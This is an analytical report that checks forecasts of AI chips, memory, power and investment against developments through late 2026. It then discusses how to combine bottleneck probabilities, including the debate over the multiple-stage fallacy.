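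Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes one or two quarters, 12 to 16 million of these were running, and the five labs used between 38% and 51% of them. Much of the rest ran other companies' language models, image generators, and systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

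The big cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

### Scoring the forecasts

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) estimated that AI developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and news articles, before 2026. By 2024, developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and to train on the same text several times. The paper's revision that year put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

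The first date has passed, and developers have not run out of usable text. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about 40 trillion tokens, among the largest amounts any developer has disclosed. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs even less:

tokens = √(10²⁶ ÷ 0.3) ≈ 18 trillion

With six times as many tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 45 trillion tokens, still only 15% of the stock. The revised forecast runs to 2032, so it is too early to score.

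Epoch AI predicted in August 2024 that power would be the first input to limit the largest training runs by 2030. Its central estimate was that US power capacity for AI would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or about 47% a year, which implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. If the world's 12 to 16 million working H100-equivalents each drew as much power as OpenAI's, they needed 13 to 17 GW. Even if only half were in the United States, they needed 6.5 to 8.5 GW there, so the US power supply for AI had grown at least as fast as the central estimate.

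Chip supply also grew quickly. Epoch AI had expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, but the computing capacity installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. Part of the difference is that chips became more powerful, while Epoch AI's forecast counted only the number of chips.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which forecast that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2024 to 100 million in 2030. Its power use would grow at the same rate, from 100 MW to 100 GW.

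xAI's first Colossus data center reached the 2024 figure on time. For 2026, the company planned to expand its second to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would meet the next one. Aschenbrenner also expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, roughly half the rate Epoch AI now reports. His later figures are much harder to reach. The 100 GW cluster of 2030 would need at least six times the power that Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training run to draw.

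In the compute forecast published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, Romeo Dean expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That growth rate gives 18 million for the end of 2025, close to the 20 million sold by then. If the total keeps tripling each year, it will reach 180 million by the end of 2027, so Dean may have been too cautious.

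The scenario gave its fictional leading company 2 GW of power and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 GW and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The scenario was somewhat further off on training compute. It had the company releasing a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by then, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that year.

| | Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
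|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Developers still have usable text | Wrong |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Public text runs out between 2026 and 2032 | Known training sets are far smaller than the stock | Too early |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power runs short first by 2030 | Memory is the tighter limit | Too early, but doubtful |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A cluster of 1 million H100s in 2026 | A larger one was planned for the year | On course |
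| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A cluster of 100 million H100s in 2030 | Nothing close to this size exists | Too early |
| Dean, 2025 | 100 million H100s worldwide by December 2027 | Slightly ahead at the end of 2025 | On course |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 | Grok 4 used about half that, by Epoch AI's estimate | Probably wrong |

The two forecasts that have been correct so far mostly extended a steep trend for two years or less, which makes their success less impressive. That success is also weak evidence that the trend will continue to 2030, when sustaining it would require far more money and power.

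The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since revised its forecast dates twice, neither time mainly because of chips. In December 2025 it moved them later, mainly because early AI systems now seemed likely to speed up research less than it had expected. In November 2026, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, it moved them much earlier, based mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

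### Packaging, power and memory

The supply shortage shifted during the period of these forecasts. In late 2024, the four largest AI chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, and by late 2025 the four were using 80–85% of it. But packaging is still in short supply, and TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity has also become tighter, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, which reports research by the firm TrendForce.

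Power was the next bottleneck, at least for some companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with electricity. But the cloud company CoreWeave, which took about three months to install new hardware in May 2025, took only weeks by the end of the year. Power was therefore more a local problem than a limit on the whole industry.

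Memory has been the most persistent shortage. Hardly anyone except the four designers uses high-bandwidth memory, so their share of it in 2025, over 90% compared with about 12% for advanced logic dies, does not prove that it was scarce. Their share also rose partly because new US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, to whom Samsung had shipped about seven million memory stacks in December 2024, just before that market closed.

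Prices and orders are better evidence. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. SK Hynix has reportedly sold all its 2026 output. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to open. CSIS expects data centers to take about 70% of all memory in 2026. In June 2026, carmakers, medical device companies and retailers asked the US government for help with the shortage.

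Epoch AI and CSIS expect the memory shortage to last through at least 2027. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent investigations would be, because outsiders learn about memory supply mostly from the same three manufacturers.

Some of the demand may also be precautionary. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, about 40% of world output. By Dylan Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of AI chips needs 170,000 wafers:

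900,000 × 12 ÷ 170,000 ≈ 64 GW a year

OpenAI forecasts a total capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. It may want its reserved memory wafers for later years or other equipment, but it is unlikely to need that many soon. If other customers have reserved memory in the same way, the shortage could end sooner than the order books suggest.

### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

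OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. A company can outgrow the world total as long as other users have chips for it to take over. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they can expand by outbidding a cloud company's other customers.

They have had the money to do so. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. It agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Demand like this has helped push up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30% in 2026. But the Colossus deal only moved chips from one leading lab to another, so it did not increase the labs' combined share.

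Epoch AI illustrates how long this can continue. Suppose the two largest labs together have 20% of the world's AI computing, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The first row of the table uses Epoch AI's assumptions, and the other two show how much the timing depends on the gap between the growth rates.

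| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to a 40% share | Years to 80% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 3.5x | 3x | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

If all five leading labs grew this fast, the limit would come sooner: their combined share of the world's AI chips would rise from 38–51% at the end of 2025 to 100% between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In practice, their growth would slow before then, because the remaining users would be the ones willing to pay the most.

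After that, the labs could keep quadrupling their computing only if the whole industry did. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about threefold:

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of current world output. This estimate may be too high, because in 2025 computing tripled while the cloud companies' spending rose 70%. If that relation between computing and spending held, spending in 2029 would be about $5 trillion. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

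### Whether investors will keep paying

Forecasts of spending have been accurate so far. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This was easy to forecast because the companies tell investors their plans in advance. Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for the whole year requires growth to continue at about 70% a year. Epoch AI expects the companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

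These companies already spend most of their operating profits on the build-out, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. In autumn 2026 shareholders became more doubtful. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

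AI companies can still raise money on the stock market despite the fall. Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At about $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for only 1.6 GW of data centers if Anthropic bought them outright. OpenAI may find it harder to raise money. According to a Radar Digital headline, its revenue is stagnant and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash.

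Lower share prices affect construction slowly. Most chips arriving in early 2027 are ones that companies ordered before share prices fell, so the first clear sign of a slowdown would be lower spending plans for 2027 and 2028. Cloud companies with large profits could keep spending longer than labs that depend on new investors.

The world's computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Chip companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they had sold the same number in 2026 and again in 2027, the world's total would still have risen by two-thirds in the first year, from 20 million to 33 million, and by another 40% in the second.

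### Training runs stayed smaller than expected

Forecasters mostly counted chips, gigawatts and the FLOP used in the largest training run, assuming that better AI would need more of all three. That assumption has held up poorly for the FLOP used in the largest training run.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in ability.

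The table compares this with other figures.

| | FLOP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Leading model of late 2025 | 10²⁷ | *AI 2027*'s forecast |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Largest run at the end of 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's 2024 trend |

The last row is calculated backward from the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by the end of 2030, assuming fourfold growth a year. Most Claude models used less than an eighth of that amount. But Epoch AI was forecasting the largest run, and Kaplan was describing only "most" models, so a few could have been much larger.

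In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring large computer clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim was consistent with Anthropic's biggest models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that its next flagship would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of what he had expected before. A model of that size released in mid-2027 would be almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend, so the forecast for the largest run may still prove right. Anthropic has delayed the start of that model's training from November to January for safety reasons, a kind of delay that can't be predicted from chip supply.

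The smaller runs did not result from a lack of chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it averages 40% of that for 90 days, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so such a run would have occupied less than 3% of them for three months.

The labs also needed computing to serve users and run experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments, not final training runs. A very large run would have displaced this work. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three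 months in early 2025. GPT-5, released that summer, used less computing in its first stage of training than GPT-4.5 had.

By then OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, against 149 for o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

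Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss has since begun to improve quickly again, so pretraining may account for more of the progress from now on.

Anthropic seems to have expected larger models sooner. In a March 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

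### Whether scarce computing would stop progress

The Claude figures are strong evidence that AI can advance without a bigger training run each time. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, made by some people, that progress will stall once companies can no longer get many more chips. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, even though training runs did not start growing faster then.

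The labs' total computing grew greatly over the same period, so the figures do not show that AI can advance without more of it. OpenAI got from GPT-4 to o3 without a larger pretraining run, but it had many more chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

How much a shortage would matter therefore depends on whether better algorithms require more computing to discover. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computing. Epoch AI arrives at such estimates by comparing models' abilities with the computing used to train them, and attributing the remaining improvement to software. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, the two effects multiply:

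4 × 6 = 24-fold growth in effective compute

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of this growth. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 78% of its old pace. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 56% of that pace.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms also depend on more computing, so the same fall from fourfold to twofold would cut progress to 50%, and a complete stop would eventually end progress.

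Some evidence supports their caution. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a study comparing the computing efficiency of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with that of the older LSTM. The Transformer was about six times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 28 times at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives about 91 times. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore comes from running them at larger scale. A computing shortage would stop this part from growing, though it would not undo the gains already made.

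AI systems that do research could weaken the link between computing and progress. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In his summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders cannot check how much computing this research used.

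The best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many come from Chinese companies, which have much less access to advanced chips. Their success does not show how fast the leaders could advance with no new chips, because developers with fewer chips can also learn from the leaders' published ideas and their models' answers. A better test would be a leading lab whose total computing power stayed flat for a year or more, which has not happened since 2022.

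A shortage would probably affect customers before it affected training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A lab could still find 32,000 chips for a training run, but it would have to turn customers away, raise prices or take chips from its researchers' experiments. Losing customers would also leave it with less money to expand.

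## Combining several bottlenecks into one probability

A lab that runs short of memory may also be short of power or money, so a forecaster who has studied each bottleneck separately still has to combine the results. How they combine them can change the final probability as much as the evidence about any single input.

### Whether constraints fail together

Suppose an expansion needs enough chips, memory, power and money, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all is:

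0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

If the same events decide all four, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 80%. The chance could also be lower than 41%. It would be only 20% if two shortages never happened at once, because the four 20% risks would add up to 80%. Inputs that compete for the same workers or materials push the chance toward 20%.

Funding pushes the other way, because it affects everything else. Suppose there is a 70% chance that investors keep paying, in which case each constraint has a 95% chance of being overcome. If they stop, each has a 45% chance. Each constraint still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of overcoming all four is now:

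0.7 × 0.95⁴ + 0.3 × 0.45⁴ ≈ 58%

In its 2024 study of the largest possible training run, Epoch AI included links between bottlenecks as correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means that two quantities always rise and fall together. It set the correlation between growth in data center power and growth in chip production at 0.5, reasoning that investors who pay for chips will also pay for power.

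### Why the expected minimum is so low

Uncertainty lowers a forecast of total output even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose the memory supply will be enough for either 100,000 or 200,000 chips a month, with equal odds, and the same is true of packaging. Each input is expected to allow 150,000. But output reaches 200,000 only if both supplies turn out high, which has a one-in-four chance if they are independent:

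0.75 × 100,000 + 0.25 × 200,000 = 125,000

With four such inputs, expected output falls to about 106,000, but a forecaster who took the lowest of the four averages would still predict 150,000.

Epoch AI's ranges for power, chips, data and latency show the same effect. The table shows the probability that each constraint would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, assuming each 80% range comes from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

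| | Middle of the range (FLOP) | Chance of allowing 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
| Chips | 7 × 10²⁹ | 80% |
| Data | 3 × 10³⁰ | 82% |
| Latency | 2 × 10³¹ | Over 99% |

If the four constraints are independent, the chance that all of them allow the run is about 32%. A correlation of 0.5 between power and chips raises it to about 37%, and if all four are perfectly correlated, it is 50%. The median size of the largest feasible run is about 10²⁹ FLOP if the constraints are independent, half of what power alone would allow.

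These chances are lower than Epoch AI's conclusion implies, which was that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. A small part of the gap comes from the bell curves, since Epoch AI's median for chips, 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is somewhat above the middle of its range. Epoch AI also made cautious assumptions, such as leaving out AI-generated data. If such data removed the data limit entirely, the 32% would rise to 40%. But Epoch AI's headline figure is also the middle of its lowest range, which is the right median for all the constraints combined only if they move together.

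### A forecast with ten steps

The best-known attempt to multiply such probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

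| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI do not | 90% |
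| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The 46% for chips and power is itself a combined estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 51% chance that the world would make enough silicon wafers and a 57% chance that it would have enough power. Multiplying these would give 29%. They used 46% instead because the demand for both wafers and power depends on how much computing the AI requires. If it requires little, both supplies are probably sufficient.

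They doubted a fast expansion largely because of history, pointing to the recent chip shortage and the years it takes to build fabs and power plants. Epoch AI's figures partly support this doubt. TSMC's wafer capacity grew only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and the newest US nuclear plant took about 14 years. But gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

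The world's AI computing capacity has grown far faster than its wafer capacity since 2023, tripling in 2025 alone. Chip designers achieved this with better chips, more packaging and a larger share of existing wafers. AI used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, so its share can keep rising for a while, but not all the way to 2043. Once its share stops rising, growth will depend much more on new fabs.

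The result over 20 years depends heavily on how fast chipmakers invest. Epoch AI estimates that if TSMC's investment grew 50% a year instead of its usual 15%, wafer capacity could grow 27% a year:

at 8% a year: 1.08²⁰ ≈ 5 times as much capacity

at 27% a year: 1.27²⁰ ≈ 120 times as much

ASML plans to raise its output by about 30% a year through 2028, which suggests that suppliers are preparing for something closer to the faster rate. On this evidence, 46% looks somewhat low, though nobody knows whether the industry could keep up such growth for two decades.

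However, the chip and power estimate has little effect on the combined probability, which would rise only from 0.4% to 0.9% even if enough chips and power were certain to be available. The 16% estimate for running costs matters much more.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this way of forecasting can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

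Yudkowsky thinks Silver failed to imagine how different the race would look if Trump had already won the early stages. A candidate who has done that is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start. Similarly, in a world where AI already does most work cheaply, investors would have very good reasons to pay for more fabs.

People also tend to overlook alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass Silver's last stage. People tend to avoid very high probabilities too, which matters more as the list of steps gets longer. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of 3%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

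Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, but said he had made each probability conditional on them. He added that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, and that one was Kaufman's own forecast, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Businesses regularly use the method successfully, for instance to predict what share of a website's visitors will click on a product and then buy it.

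Kaufman's business example is good, but it works partly because the company can measure each rate. It knows how many people buy after clicking, so it doesn't have to imagine what such people are like. Nobody has comparable data on how fast governments would approve power plants in a world with cheap human-level AI.

### Surpluses that make up for shortfalls

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related objection in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required success at too many separate steps. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. That method gives a chance of only 1 in 32. If the quantities vary symmetrically, the true chance is 1 in 2, because a high quantity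 can make up for a low one.

For AI, better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and smarter software for clumsier robots. Christiano conceded that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had allowed for very efficient algorithms in their estimate of running costs, but this left him unsure what some of their other percentages measured.

Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional and that some would have been far lower unconditionally. He also said the 70% for war was the chance that no war would delay the AI beyond 2043, not the chance of avoiding war, and that he expected most wars not to cause such a delay. Christiano answered that war was then one of many influences on the date, and that the list should also include events that could bring the date forward.

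Christiano's objection is strong against the full list of ten steps, because the list has five steps for events that delay AI and none for events that speed it up. The objection is weaker against a forecast of chip output in the next year or two. Under the minimum rule, extra power can't replace missing memory, so a forecaster has to ask whether every input will be sufficient.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also responded to the objection that multiplying enough steps always gives a tiny probability. Their estimate for 2100 was 41%, so their approach does not rule out large probabilities. They invited critics to supply their own figures. The table shows how the combined probability changes if each step is somewhat more likely.

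| Change | Chance of all ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Chips and power rise from 46% to 80% | 0.7% |
| Every step's chance of failure falls by a quarter | 2.9% |
| Every step's chance of failure falls by half | 12% |

Cutting each chance of failure by a quarter raises a 60% chance of success to 70% and a 90% chance to 92.5%. Few people could justify choosing 60% over 70%, or 90% over 92.5%, yet together the changes make the final probability seven times as high. The estimate of "less than 1%" is therefore much less certain than it appears.

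A single alternative route could matter even more. A 5% chance that AI reached the goal without the ten steps would put the total above 5%, however small the product of the ten steps' probabilities. Sanders thought his main disagreement with Christiano was over how much AI would speed up its own development. METR later found that AI probably explained most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which supports Christiano on this point.

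Adding up the chances of several routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who wants an event to look likely can list many ways it might happen and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Ten routes with a 1% chance each add up to at most 10%, but a forecaster who rounds each up to 5% could report as much as 50%.

### When breaking up a question helps

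Experiments give some support for splitting a hard question into parts. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalyzed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying its components. Decomposition improved accuracy for nine problems about extreme and very uncertain quantities, but not for six problems about more ordinary ones. New experiments in the paper, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, showed the same advantage for extreme quantities.

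That result supports using the method for questions such as how many H100-equivalents the world will have in 2030. Few people could guess such a large number directly, but they may know something about wafers, packaging and the performance of each chip.

There is less evidence on probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The students were more accurate and more consistent when they judged each probability twice, once assuming a related event had happened and once assuming it had not. This method counts success in both cases, whereas a chain of required steps counts only the case in which every step succeeds. The questions also had known answers, so the students were not predicting new technology. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds too little research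 on multiplying probabilities to settle whether it improves forecasts.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that errors are particularly dangerous when they all point the same way. If a forecaster estimates four components and each is 20% too low, the product is 59% too low. If two are 20% too low and two are 25% too high, the errors cancel exactly. A forecaster who is generally pessimistic about factories will probably underestimate every component, and splitting the question into more parts will make the combined error larger.

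### Making a combined forecast easier to check

A forecaster should give a range for each input, because single figures hide the effect of taking the minimum across the inputs. Ranges can also be tested. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them, and if only half do, the ranges were too narrow. Earlier tests on energy costs found that experts' ranges were often too narrow.

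Forecasters who publish their assumed correlations, and not only their final ranges, let readers find mistakes. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of +0.5 between the growth of data center power and the length of training runs, because it expects developers to train for longer if power is scarce. But that would make the correlation negative, since slow growth in power would go with long runs. Longer runs make up for scarce power, so a positive correlation, which combines scarce power with short runs, makes the range of possible training runs too wide.

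The forecast also needs an allowance for constraints that nobody listed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that some unlisted input stops an otherwise feasible expansion, the 32% calculated above falls to 29%. This allowance should be applied only once, at the end. Kaufman found that his first cryonics estimate had so many separate categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. The size of the allowance is mostly guesswork for now, but forecasters could estimate it better by counting how often past shortages involved an input missing from earlier lists. They should also count unexpected workarounds.

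Combining an inside view with an outside view offers some protection against a bad model. Denain and Rivière's two forecasts for humanoid robots, 5 to 10 million and 10 to 30 million a year, have midpoints on a logarithmic scale of about 7 and 17 million, which average to about 11 million on the same scale. When the estimates are far apart, the result depends heavily on the type of average used. If one method gives 0.4% and another 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is under 3%. In that case it is better to report both estimates and explain why they disagree.

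There is indirect evidence for using both views. The intelligence tournament described earlier included a course on comparison classes and another on examining assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the two courses improved accuracy by about the same amount. This result gives no reason to rely on only one approach, though the tournament did not test an average of the two.

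Hindcasts can test the whole calculation as well as its parts. Epoch AI published its model's code and inputs, so someone could enter only what was known in 2018 and compare the result with the largest training run of 2024. The hard part is choosing the old inputs without being influenced by what happened next. The effort can be worthwhile, since Farmer and Lafond learned from hindcasts that their basic formula understated the errors.

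Forecasters can choose indicators that will show within a year or two whether each constraint is easing. The table lists some based on companies' plans and published forecasts.

| Indicator | Deadline | Constraint it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ASML makes 85 EUV machines in a year | End of 2027 | Chipmaking tools |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab starts volume production | September 2027 | Logic wafers |
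| OpenAI has at least 10 GW of capacity | End of 2027 | Power and buildings |
| The largest cloud companies spend over $1 trillion in a year | End of 2027 | Funding |

Each forecaster would write down a probability for every row, and a Brier score would later show whose forecasts were more accurate. They would also forecast how many of the four will happen, which would test their view of the correlations. If each indicator has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%. With the shared funding risk from the earlier example, that chance is about 2.7%, or 17 times as high. One set of four results can't settle which view is right, but a new set each year would gradually show whether bottlenecks tend to ease together.
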